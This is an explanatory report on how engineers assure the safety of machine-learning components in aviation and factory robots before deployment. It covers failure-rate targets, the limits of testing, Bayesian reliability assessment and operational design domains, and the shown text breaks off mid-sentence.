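# Safety assurance for AI in aircraft cockpits and factory robots before deployment

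## The systems, and why ordinary safety methods do not fully cover them

Safety assurance means showing, before a machine enters service, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and factory engineers have done this for decades, using written standards, permitted failure rates and set ways of developing software. They now also have to assure systems that use machine learning, a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples they supply. Such a system may advise a pilot which way to turn or control the movement of a factory robot's arm.

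### AI in the cockpit

Researchers have studied collision avoidance more closely than most other cockpit uses of AI. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that warn of nearby aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. An optimisation program scores every possible advisory in advance for each combination of distance, angle, speed and other variables, and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the nearest entry and picks the advisory with the best score. In ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, the horizontal table offers five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this table takes up over 2 gigabytes even after thinning, while older certified avionics would need it to be below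 about 120 megabytes. They trained neural networks (layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights) to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold.

The second use is interpreting camera images. A traffic detector searches the image for other aircraft. A runway detector finds the runway, and a computer can use its outline to work out where the aircraft is relative to the landing path. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has completed joint projects on both with the Swiss company Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) covers products including Daedalean's PilotEye, which looks for hazards around small aircraft, and Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot whose makers aim for autonomous flight later.

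Decision aids work with information rather than images. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew organise what it knows, compare options and see what is uncertain, while the pilot still makes the decision. Some decision aids may use a language model, a network that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Such a model could answer a spoken question about a diversion airport, but the answer could be fluent and wrong. EASA's long-term plan for AI includes large language models, but its 2024 guidance covers only more established kinds of machine learning, mainly learning from labelled examples.

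### AI on the factory floor

The most limited use of AI in factory robots is vision-guided picking. A camera views a bin of loose parts, and a neural network locates the parts and chooses where the gripper should hold one. Conventional software then plans the path and moves the arm.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words ("put the bracket in the left tray") into robot movements. During a task, it repeatedly takes in the latest images and outputs the next short movement, such as shifting the gripper a few millimetres. It does not need a separate program for each part or tray. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, is one example. Because the same network interprets the words, recognises the objects and directs the motion, an error in any of these can cause a wrong movement.

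Such models can control humanoid robots, among other machines. Mint reported in 2026 that robots from the American company Agility were already working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory.

### How much the human still decides

EASA sorts aviation AI by the part left to the human. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, gave four levels, and its earlier guidance supplies examples for all but the lowest:

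- Level 0: the AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision. Software that sorts archived flight recordings for storage would fit.
- Level 1: the AI supports a person who decides. It may suggest a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends.
- Level 2: the AI carries out actions, and sometimes takes decisions, while a person watches and can override it. An assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach belongs here.
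- Level 3: the AI has authority of its own, and the person has limited oversight or none. One operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end a drone's flight when an alert comes up.

Levels 1 to 3 each have two subdivisions. Level 1A improves the information in front of the pilot, as a traffic detector does, while 1B helps the pilot choose between courses of action. The person keeps full authority at 2A but shares it with the system at 2B, as with a virtual co-pilot. At 3A a human can step in after an alert, and at 3B there is no human in the operation. The level describes the most the system can do, so it does not change during a flight, and EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level if they are in doubt. EASA (2026) extended its guidance to Level 3 in a draft published for comment in June.

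The level does not measure danger. A Level 1 adviser that advises a pilot to turn towards another aircraft may do more harm than a Level 2 assistant that sets the wrong cabin lighting.

### Faults, failures and permitted rates

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a narrow sense. A fault is a defect or disturbance inside a system, such as moisture behind a camera lens. A failure occurs when the system does not do what it should as a result, such as when a runway detector places the runway thirty metres too far to the left. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, in this case an aircraft close to the ground and heading for the grass. A safe state is a condition the system can enter after a failure without causing harm, such as a robot arm at rest with its brakes on.

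Faults come from hardware failures or design errors. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, as when a relay welds shut or a memory chip loses bits, and a manufacturer can estimate how often this happens by observing thousands of identical parts. A design error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Duplication helps against hardware failures, since two relays rarely weld shut in the same hour, but it does little against design errors, because two computers with the same wrong program will give the same wrong answer at the same moment.

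Aviation safety assessments therefore treat only hardware as failing at random, EASA notes, and do not put a reliability figure on software. They rely instead on a disciplined development process to keep errors out, and on the design of the whole system to contain those that remain. Machinery engineers use the term "systematic failures" for those that come from mistakes in specification, implementation or modification. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety of machine controls, requires a written plan to guard against them, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association.

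A learned model fits awkwardly into this scheme. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image, although some robot models add random sampling. Mint's contrast between "deterministic" older industrial robots and "probabilistic" AI-driven ones is therefore a little loose. The network's mistakes are closer to design errors, because every copy has them. But nobody knows in advance which images will arrive or which of those the network will get wrong, so from outside the mistakes look like random events that occur at some rate.

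Both industries set graded limits on how often a failure may occur. For large aeroplanes, the limit depends on how severe the failure's effect would be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current American guidance on showing compliance. The severity also determines the development assurance level, which specifies how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

| Severity category | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Development assurance level |
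|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board, or a large loss of safety margin | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | about 10⁻⁵ | C |

Minor failures, which slightly reduce safety margins, correspond to level D, and those with no effect on safety correspond to level E. The top row is based on the rule that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, expresses as an average of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

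In machinery, each safety function has a performance level (PL) from a to e. A safety function is a defined reaction to a defined event, such as a robot arm stopping within half a second when someone opens the gate. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the average rates of dangerous failure for each level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
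| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |

The strictest machinery grade allows a failure rate ten to a hundred times higher than aviation's, but the two rates measure different events. The aviation rate is for the condition that causes the catastrophe, whereas the machinery rate is for the loss of a protection, which harms someone only if they need that protection while it is out of action.

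### How engineers assure ordinary software

Software has no failure rate of its own, so the development assurance level determines how carefully people must write and check it. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C.

One ordinary safety method is tracing, which links each requirement to the code that carries it out. Suppose the software must sound a warning when height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the height with 500, checks the gear switch and triggers the warning. A reviewer can then match that line to the requirement. Reviewers also trace from code back to requirements, and somebody has to explain or remove any code that doesn't trace to one.

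The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough to show this for the gear warning: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning). If some code never runs during tests based on the requirements, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

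This gives good reason to think that someone has looked at every piece of the program's behaviour, because a programmer wrote each piece on purpose, but it does not prove that the program is free of errors.

### Why this says little about learned weights

Take a runway detector, with the requirement "detect the runway". The program that runs the detector is short. It repeats one small calculation a great many times, typically of this form:

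y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values come from the image or from the previous layer, the w values are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and "max" replaces any negative result with zero. Everything the detector has learned about runways is stored in the weights and the b values, and an image network commonly has millions of them.

An engineer can trace a requirement to recognise runways to the whole network but no further, because no single weight represents "runway". Each weight is used in the calculation for pictures of runways, motorways and ploughed fields alike, and changing it slightly would probably shift the output a little for all of them. A reviewer also can't work out what a particular weight is for, because training left it at that value when the total error on the examples was low.

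Code coverage works even less well. One photograph, even of a cornfield, is normally enough to run every line of the calculation and take both branches of the "max" step. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would score the same full coverage as the finished product, because the code is identical and only the weights differ.

The requirement also lacks detail. A programmer can implement "below 500 feet" exactly as written, but "detect the runway" does not specify what a runway looks like in rain, at dusk, or with half its markings worn away. The training images supply that detail, so they serve as much of the specification, though no one has reviewed them as one. EASA says more generally that the behaviour of a data-driven system may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down step by step.

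ACAS Xu is a useful test of the argument because, unusually, it has a complete specification in which the table gives the correct advisory for every entry. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared the table, entry by entry, with five of the 45 networks that researchers most often use in its place. The networks matched the table on 92 to 99% of entries where it gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70% of entries where it calls for a turn. Each network has six layers of 50 units, with 13,305 adjustable numbers in total, and all 45 can run on the same code. Complete tracing and coverage of that code would therefore not have revealed the disagreement.

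The mismatches would not necessarily cause collisions, because the comparison counts both a missing warning and a weak left turn in place of a strong one as mismatches. Julian and colleagues had found 90 to 94% agreement on turns for their own network, and in simulated encounters their compressed system did better than the original table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The two teams also worked from tables of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Finding out how the networks performed required comparing them with the tables and running simulations.

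ACAS Xu even has a workaround for the problem. Boniol and colleagues compressed each of the five 944-megabyte tables into a decision diagram of under 3 megabytes that reproduces every advisory exactly. The diagrams omit the scores behind the advisories, so they can handle only one intruding aircraft at a time. A runway detector has no similar workaround, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible image.

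Ordinary safety methods still apply to the camera driver, the display and the code that does the arithmetic. For the learned part, the aerospace standards body SAE International reviewed existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and outlined what a new one would need. EASA holds that current development assurance does not suit learning processes. It proposes to add "learning assurance", the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model through its data, training and verification. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would at first accept no machine-learning component at development assurance level A or B, the levels for functions where an error could do the most damage.

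For machinery, DGUV points out that the software section of the 2023 standard contains no specific requirements for AI. In a factory, this gap is often acceptable because the AI can be kept out of the safety function. The network moves the arm, while a separate chain of conventional parts (a gate switch, a safety controller, a brake) stops it. The cage around Agility's robots works on a similar principle. Nobody has to show that the AI will never make a wrong movement, as long as people are outside the barrier or the arm stops in time.

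This works because a robot arm can usually stop safely. Frequent false alarms interrupt production, but a designer can still set the protection to react at the slightest doubt. Exceptions include an arm that holds a heavy load over someone and a two-legged robot, which falls over if it loses power.

An aircraft must keep flying even when its AI stops working. If the runway detector shuts down at 200 feet, the aircraft is still descending, and the pilot has a few seconds to find the runway by eye or climb away. A monitor that switches the AI off too readily therefore adds risk. Engineers have to grade the severity of losing the function as well as the severity of a wrong output, and the pilot or simpler system that takes over must be able to fly the aircraft from the point where the AI left it.

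## How rarely the system may fail, and how much testing would show it

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list the system's functions, such as warning the crew of traffic or locating the runway, and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or kept running but gave wrong results. They put each effect in a severity category, which sets how often the failure may occur. If a runway detector shuts down in clear weather and warns the crew, that may be only a minor failure, because the pilot can look out of the window. If the same detector places the runway thirty metres to the left of its true position in fog, with no warning, the effect could be catastrophic.

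The permitted rate applies to the effect on the aircraft, and several components may cause that effect. Engineers divide the rate among them, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that has the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. If any one cause is enough, the small probabilities add up, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour could be split into 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the camera, 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the computer and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the display. If the event requires two causes at once, the probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent. Two components that each fail on one flight in 1,000 would then fail together on one flight in a million. Two cameras that both work poorly in fog are not independent, so they will fail together far more often than that.

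### From a safety target to a detection rate

A learned component needs one more step, because its developers measure how many images it gets right, not how many times it fails per hour. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through this step for an aircraft emergency braking system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network searches each camera image for the sign, and a fixed rule alerts the crew if the network has found it in enough of 12 successive images. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai does not cover that function.

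Pilots are supposed to see the sign without help, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Over an average flight of four hours, the limit amounts to 4 × 10⁻³.
2. The fault tree allots a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the learned component misses.
3. An average flight meets two signs, so the target for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.
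4. The rule requires a detection in at least 6 of the 12 images, so 7 misses defeat it. If m is the chance of a miss in one image, the chance of missing the sign altogether is the sum of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ for every i from 7 to 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12.
5. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin.

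So a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 becomes a requirement to find the sign in nine images out of ten. The result is sensitive to small choices. An earlier assessment of the same system used 5 detections out of 12 and a miss rate of up to 0.19. For that combination, Pai's formula gives a probability of missing a sign of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

The calculation assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else in view looks like the sign. It covers missed signs but not false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. It also assumes that every image has the same chance of a miss, independent of the others, which is plainly untrue. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The system has to detect the sign from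 no more than 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for taking images, so all 12 come from little more than a second.

Suppose that on one approach in 1,000 the sun is low behind the sign and the network misses it in every image. Those approaches add only 0.001 to the average miss rate, so the network can still easily meet the limit of 0.1. But it misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the allowed rate. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirement. To check the finished component, engineers have to run it on realistic sequences of images and count missed signs as well as missed images.

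Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to this whole style of analysis. Engineers devised fault trees for random hardware failures, not for design errors. Pai puts the randomness in the images:

probability of failure = the sum of the frequencies of all the inputs that the network gets wrong

A failure rate is then meaningful if someone knows how often each kind of image occurs. It still doesn't help a designer find out why the network fails, which is the other part of Khlaaf's complaint.

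### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from commands instead of broken parts. The analysts first write down the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command they ask whether it could create a hazard in any of four ways:

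- the controller does not give it when it should
- the controller gives it when it should not
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Last, they work out how each unsafe command could come about, for instance because a controller has an outdated picture of the situation.

A fault tree made up of component failures leaves out dangerous events in which no component fails. For example, a collision adviser may correctly advise a left turn, but in the five seconds the pilot needs to respond, the other aircraft turns towards the same side. The advice is now dangerous, although the sensors, the network and the pilot have all worked as intended. Similarly, a robot arm with a vision-language-action model may put a bracket in the left tray, exactly as instructed, while a technician has a hand in the tray.

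STPA produces constraints that become safety requirements, such as "the arm must not enter the tray while a person is within reach". It does not produce a failure rate, so it can't replace the numerical analysis. It also depends on analysts to think of the right scenarios, which is harder for a robot that accepts free-form instructions because the number of possible scenarios is so large.

### The required performance level for a robot

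Machinery engineers use a shorter process to set their failure limit. Under ISO 13849-1, they assess how badly each hazard could hurt someone, how often or for how long people are exposed to it, and whether a person could avoid it. These assessments determine the required performance level of the safety function.

| Injury and exposure | A person can avoid it | A person can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|
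| Slight injury, rare or short exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or short exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

Suppose an arm moves heavy castings and a worker reaches into its area every two minutes to load the next one. The arm could crush a hand, and exposure is frequent. If the arm moves slowly and the worker can see it coming, the stop function needs PL d. At full speed it needs PL e.

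The third question is harder to answer when a learned model steers the arm. A conventional robot repeats the same movement, so workers learn its path and can keep clear of it. A vision-language-action model may move the arm along a different path each time, which gives an engineer less reason to assume that people will get out of the way in time.

### How long a test must run without a failure

Once there is a limit, someone has to show that the system meets it. The most direct way is to run the system for a long time and see whether it fails. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show that the rate is below a limit L, the test has to be so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

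e^(−LT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / L ≈ 3.0 / L

This is what engineers mean by 95% confidence. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below L. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people who make decisions with "confidence" figures use one name for two radically different ideas. The 3.0 holds only for a test with no failures. If the test plan allows one failure, it becomes about 4.7.

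*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of any failure across the fleet in that time is about one in ten, which implies that each aircraft flies roughly 3,300 hours a year. The table uses that figure for aircraft and assumes that robots run day and night.

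| Limit per hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours needed | Equivalent in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failures of aircraft | 3 billion | 900,000 aircraft-years |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous failures of aircraft | 30 million | 9,000 aircraft-years |
| 10⁻⁶ | Upper limit of PL d | 3 million | 340 robot-years |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major failures of aircraft | 300,000 | 90 aircraft-years |

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 900 years to show the first of these limits, whereas a flight-test programme for a new airliner typically lasts a few thousand hours. The PL d limit is easier to show, since 100 robots could accumulate the hours in three and a half years, though by then they would normally be in customers' factories. The hours count only if testers would notice a failure. An arm with a broken stop function behaves normally until someone needs it to stop, so testers have to keep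 triggering the function throughout the test.

Some functions act only on demand. If such a function fails with probability p per demand, its chance of passing n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3.0 / p. The braking system would have to detect about 15,000 signs in a row to show that it meets Pai's target of one missed sign in 5,000. The network would have to process only 29 images without a miss to show that it meets the per-image limit of 0.1.

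### Why video frames are not separate tests

Successive camera images show nearly the same scene in the same light, so a network that recognises the runway in one will very probably recognise it in the next, and its failures come in runs for the same reason. Counting each image as a separate demand would therefore overstate the amount of testing. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 1,800 during a one-minute approach, so nine approaches would supply the 15,000 trials if every image counted.

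Statisticians have a simple correction for this. If a group contains k images and the correlation between any two results is r, the group is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent images when estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.8, the 12 images of the braking system would be worth about 1.2 independent images.

Pai also estimates that it would take 26,393 test images to measure the network's miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. The formula requires these images to be independent and representative of real operation. Nine long videos would not meet this requirement, even if they contained that many images. It would be more accurate to count each approach as one test, though ten approaches to the same runway on the same sunny morning would still have much in common.

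### Two arguments against relying on tests

In 1993 two pairs of researchers concluded that testing could not show that software fails as rarely as aviation requires for its most critical functions. Both treated software as something that turns inputs into right or wrong answers, so their arguments also apply to neural networks, though neither was writing about machine learning.

Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would have to run to produce a failure. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, the test would take about 10¹⁰ hours on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

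They then looked at two ways round the problem. The first was to find and fix faults, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. They took data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six faults. The fitted line predicted that the program would reach the required rate after 23 faults had been removed. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years of testing.

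The other way was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together at a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the real rate of joint failures might be 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a year of testing would probably show none, so the testers would believe the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Two neural networks trained on the same images may also tend to fail together.

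Butler and Finelli allowed that a system could be tested to very low failure rates in only one case, when it receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they do not qualify.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate (the "prior") and adjusts it as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees t hours without a failure can give only even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. After a thousand such hours, the assessor can have very little confidence that the next million will be free of failure. An assessor can be confident in a very low failure rate after a feasible test only if they were nearly that confident before it started.

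They found that other evidence did not close the gap. A company's record provides only limited assurance. If nothing is known beforehand about how often the company succeeds, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real thing.

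In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that how low a failure probability can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available. They deny setting a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, though readers have sometimes taken these papers to set one. They also note that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the test correctly judges the system's answers. For a camera-based network, the simulated images must also be realistic.

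Not everyone agrees on what follows. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some practitioners think that demanding failure rates for software wastes effort and invites self-delusion. Others have cited the 1993 argument to defend aviation's reliance on a careful development process. Littlewood and Strigini reject that conclusion because good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable system, and there is little hard evidence of how much it helps.

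### Adding limited prior confidence

If test hours alone are not enough, an assessor has to use other evidence, which is hard to do without overstating the system's safety. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail, and when a test contains few or no failures, the invented parts of the prior can determine the result.

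Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for self-driving cars and counted miles. For hours without a failure, it becomes:

confidence that the rate is no higher than L = θe^(−gT) / [θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−LT)]

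Here g is a goal stricter than L, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, and T is the number of failure-free hours. The least favourable prior puts all the good systems exactly at the goal and all the others just above the limit, where a test has the most trouble telling them apart. With a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a goal of 10⁻⁷, the hours needed for 95% confidence are:

| Prior confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours needed |
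|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |

The ordinary formula requires 3.0 million, so a prior confidence of 50% does not shorten the test, while 90% shortens it by almost three-quarters. At 95% the assessor would need no test. The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, records of similar systems and, above all, checks on simple conventional safety functions, since nobody can yet prove that the learned part is correct. The method makes moderate targets easier to reach, but aviation's strictest limit, 10⁻⁹, remains out of reach. With a goal ten times stricter than that limit and 90% prior confidence, the test would still need 830 million hours, or about 250 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

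Assessors also use the method for functions that act on demand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general formula for the lowest probability of completing the next m demands without failure, given the past record and a partial prior belief. The least favourable prior for this probability differs from the one for an upper limit on the failure rate, so an assessor can't use one "cautious" prior for every question. They also cite results in which slight dependence between successive outcomes made a significant difference, so treating video frames as independent in such a formula could mislead an assessor. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a version that allows for dependent tests.

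More recent work applies the method to learned components. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In the paper's example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target and becomes 95% confident after a long run without failures, but the monitor then makes one mistake.

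After a mistake, the assessor's confidence in the monitor depends on how much detail the log contains. Suppose the mistake was a needless intervention, and the assessor had ruled out a monitor that never makes any mistake, but not one that never makes a particular type of mistake. In the least favourable prior, all the good monitors may then be ones that never intervene needlessly. The mistake rules those out, so confidence drops to zero and later successes cannot restore it. If the log records only "a failure", the same assessor keeps some confidence and can regain the rest, so the monitor looks safer when the log contains less information. One remedy is to justify a tiny minimum probability for each type of mistake, which lets confidence recover even with a detailed log.

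Even a detailed log may leave the type of mistake uncertain. When the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the log does not show whether there would otherwise have been a crash. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, and the answer depends on their simulation. A protective stop on a factory robot raises the same problem.

Two other approaches account for how a network's performance varies between situations. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) weights a classifier's errors by how often each kind of input occurs in service, and includes evidence on how well the classifier handles small changes to the input. *CUBICS* (2026) combines Bayesian estimates for particular situations with a form of logic that tracks each estimate's uncertainty.

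### When the model or its surroundings change

All these calculations apply to one system in one environment. Suppose a detector misses 1 runway in 100,000 in good light and 1 in 100 when the sun is low. If low sun accounts for 0.1% of approaches, the overall miss rate is about 2 in 100,000. If an airline then moves the aircraft to a northern route where low sun accounts for 5% of approaches, the rate rises to about 51 in 100,000, some 25 times higher, even though the network is unchanged. The hours flown on the old route provide very little evidence about how the detector performs in low sun.

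A change to the model can do as much damage. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to correct a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Programmers can see which lines of conventional software have changed, but retraining a neural network normally adjusts weights throughout it. A version that handles low sun better may therefore do worse in rain, where the old version had worked well for thousands of hours.

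Hours logged before a change still have some value if there is a sound reason to link the failure rates before and after it. Zhao and colleagues treat the two rates as unknowns and let the assessor state a limited belief about how they relate, for example that the new environment is less demanding. They also suggest that an unchanged conventional safety function may keep the overall rate roughly constant while the learned part evolves. The assessor has to support such a link with evidence, which for a retrained network means new tests before each re-approval.

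Operators can also rely less on the first estimate by deploying a system in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe such a scheme for self-driving cars, set out by Bishop and colleagues. Early operation is limited enough to keep the risk low, and each failure-free period supports a cautious forecast for the next, somewhat larger stage.

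## Defining the operating conditions and measuring test coverage

A failure rate applies only to the conditions in which engineers measured it, so they need an exact record of those conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) comes from self-driving cars, where it describes the roads, weather and speeds that the whole vehicle can handle. EASA instead uses "operational domain" (OD) for the conditions in which the whole system should work, and "ODD" for the AI component's conditions, which are defined in finer detail.

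"Daytime approaches in good visibility" might be enough for a pilot's manual, but a developer choosing training images also needs to know how low the sun may be and how small the runway may look. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues gave a first rigorous description of operational design domains (ODDs) for learned components in aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for both an operational domain (OD) and an ODD but leaves the choice of method to the developer.

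### Deriving the ODD from the operational domain

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, set out one such method. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and their example is PYCASX, an experimental collision adviser that has one neural-network component for vertical advice and another for turns. The method has six steps:

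1. Describe the users, their tasks and some typical scenarios, including a few in which conditions are too difficult for the system.
2. Write the OD as a table. Each row gives a condition and its range, and marks it as included or excluded. The rows cover fixed surroundings, the environment (such as weather and radio links) and moving objects, including the aircraft itself.
3. Divide the system into functions and mark the ones that a learned component carries out.
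4. Go through the OD row by row and keep, adapt or drop each condition, depending on whether it affects the component.
5. Convert the remaining conditions into quantities that the component receives, and add conditions that come from the rest of the system, such as sensor errors.
6. Have independent experts check the result.

The OD for PYCASX allows altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The vertical component needs only the difference in height between the two aircraft, so the ODD uses that instead. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the component looks 60 seconds ahead, so the difference can be up to 10,000 feet either way. The ODD omits latitude and longitude because the component's task is the same everywhere. It also has a column for how often each value occurs, because a model's measured performance applies only to data with a similar distribution.

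Werner and colleagues add a row for the pilot's reaction time and, like earlier researchers, set it to zero. Read strictly, this ODD excludes every human pilot, because no one reacts instantly. In another row, they assume that GPS has no error. Listing these assumptions at least lets a reviewer see and challenge them.

Anything missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers then have to check that assumption. An earlier ODD for ACAS Xu, from the European research project MLEAP, lists only six parameters: the time until the aircraft get too close, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and both speeds. Werner and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention the type of aircraft, so encounters with helicopters would count as inside the ODD. It also leaves out how sharply the aircraft can turn, even though this may affect which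 advice is best.

Their own table format is limited too, because it lists each range in a separate row and can't show that a certain speed limit applies only under certain flight rules. The ODD may therefore include combinations of conditions that never occur.

### A runway detector and a picking cell

Suppose the OD for a runway detector allows daytime approaches to runways 30 to 60 metres wide, from 3 kilometres away down to 300 metres. The camera takes images 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. The runway's approximate width in the image is then:

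width in pixels = 3,464 × runway width / distance

The narrowest runway at the longest distance is about 35 pixels wide, and the widest at the shortest distance is about 690. A short ODD might look like this, with invented but plausible values:

| Parameter | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Runway width in the image | 35 to 690 pixels | Runway partly outside the image |
| Surface | Asphalt or concrete with painted markings | Grass, gravel, snow cover |
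| Sun | At least 5° above the horizon | Sun within the camera's view |
| Visibility | At least 5 km | Fog, heavy rain |
| Bank angle | Up to 10° either way | Steeper turns |
| Camera | Clean lens, image less than 0.1 seconds old | Water or ice on the lens |

For a robot that picks parts from a bin and takes instructions in words, it might look like this:

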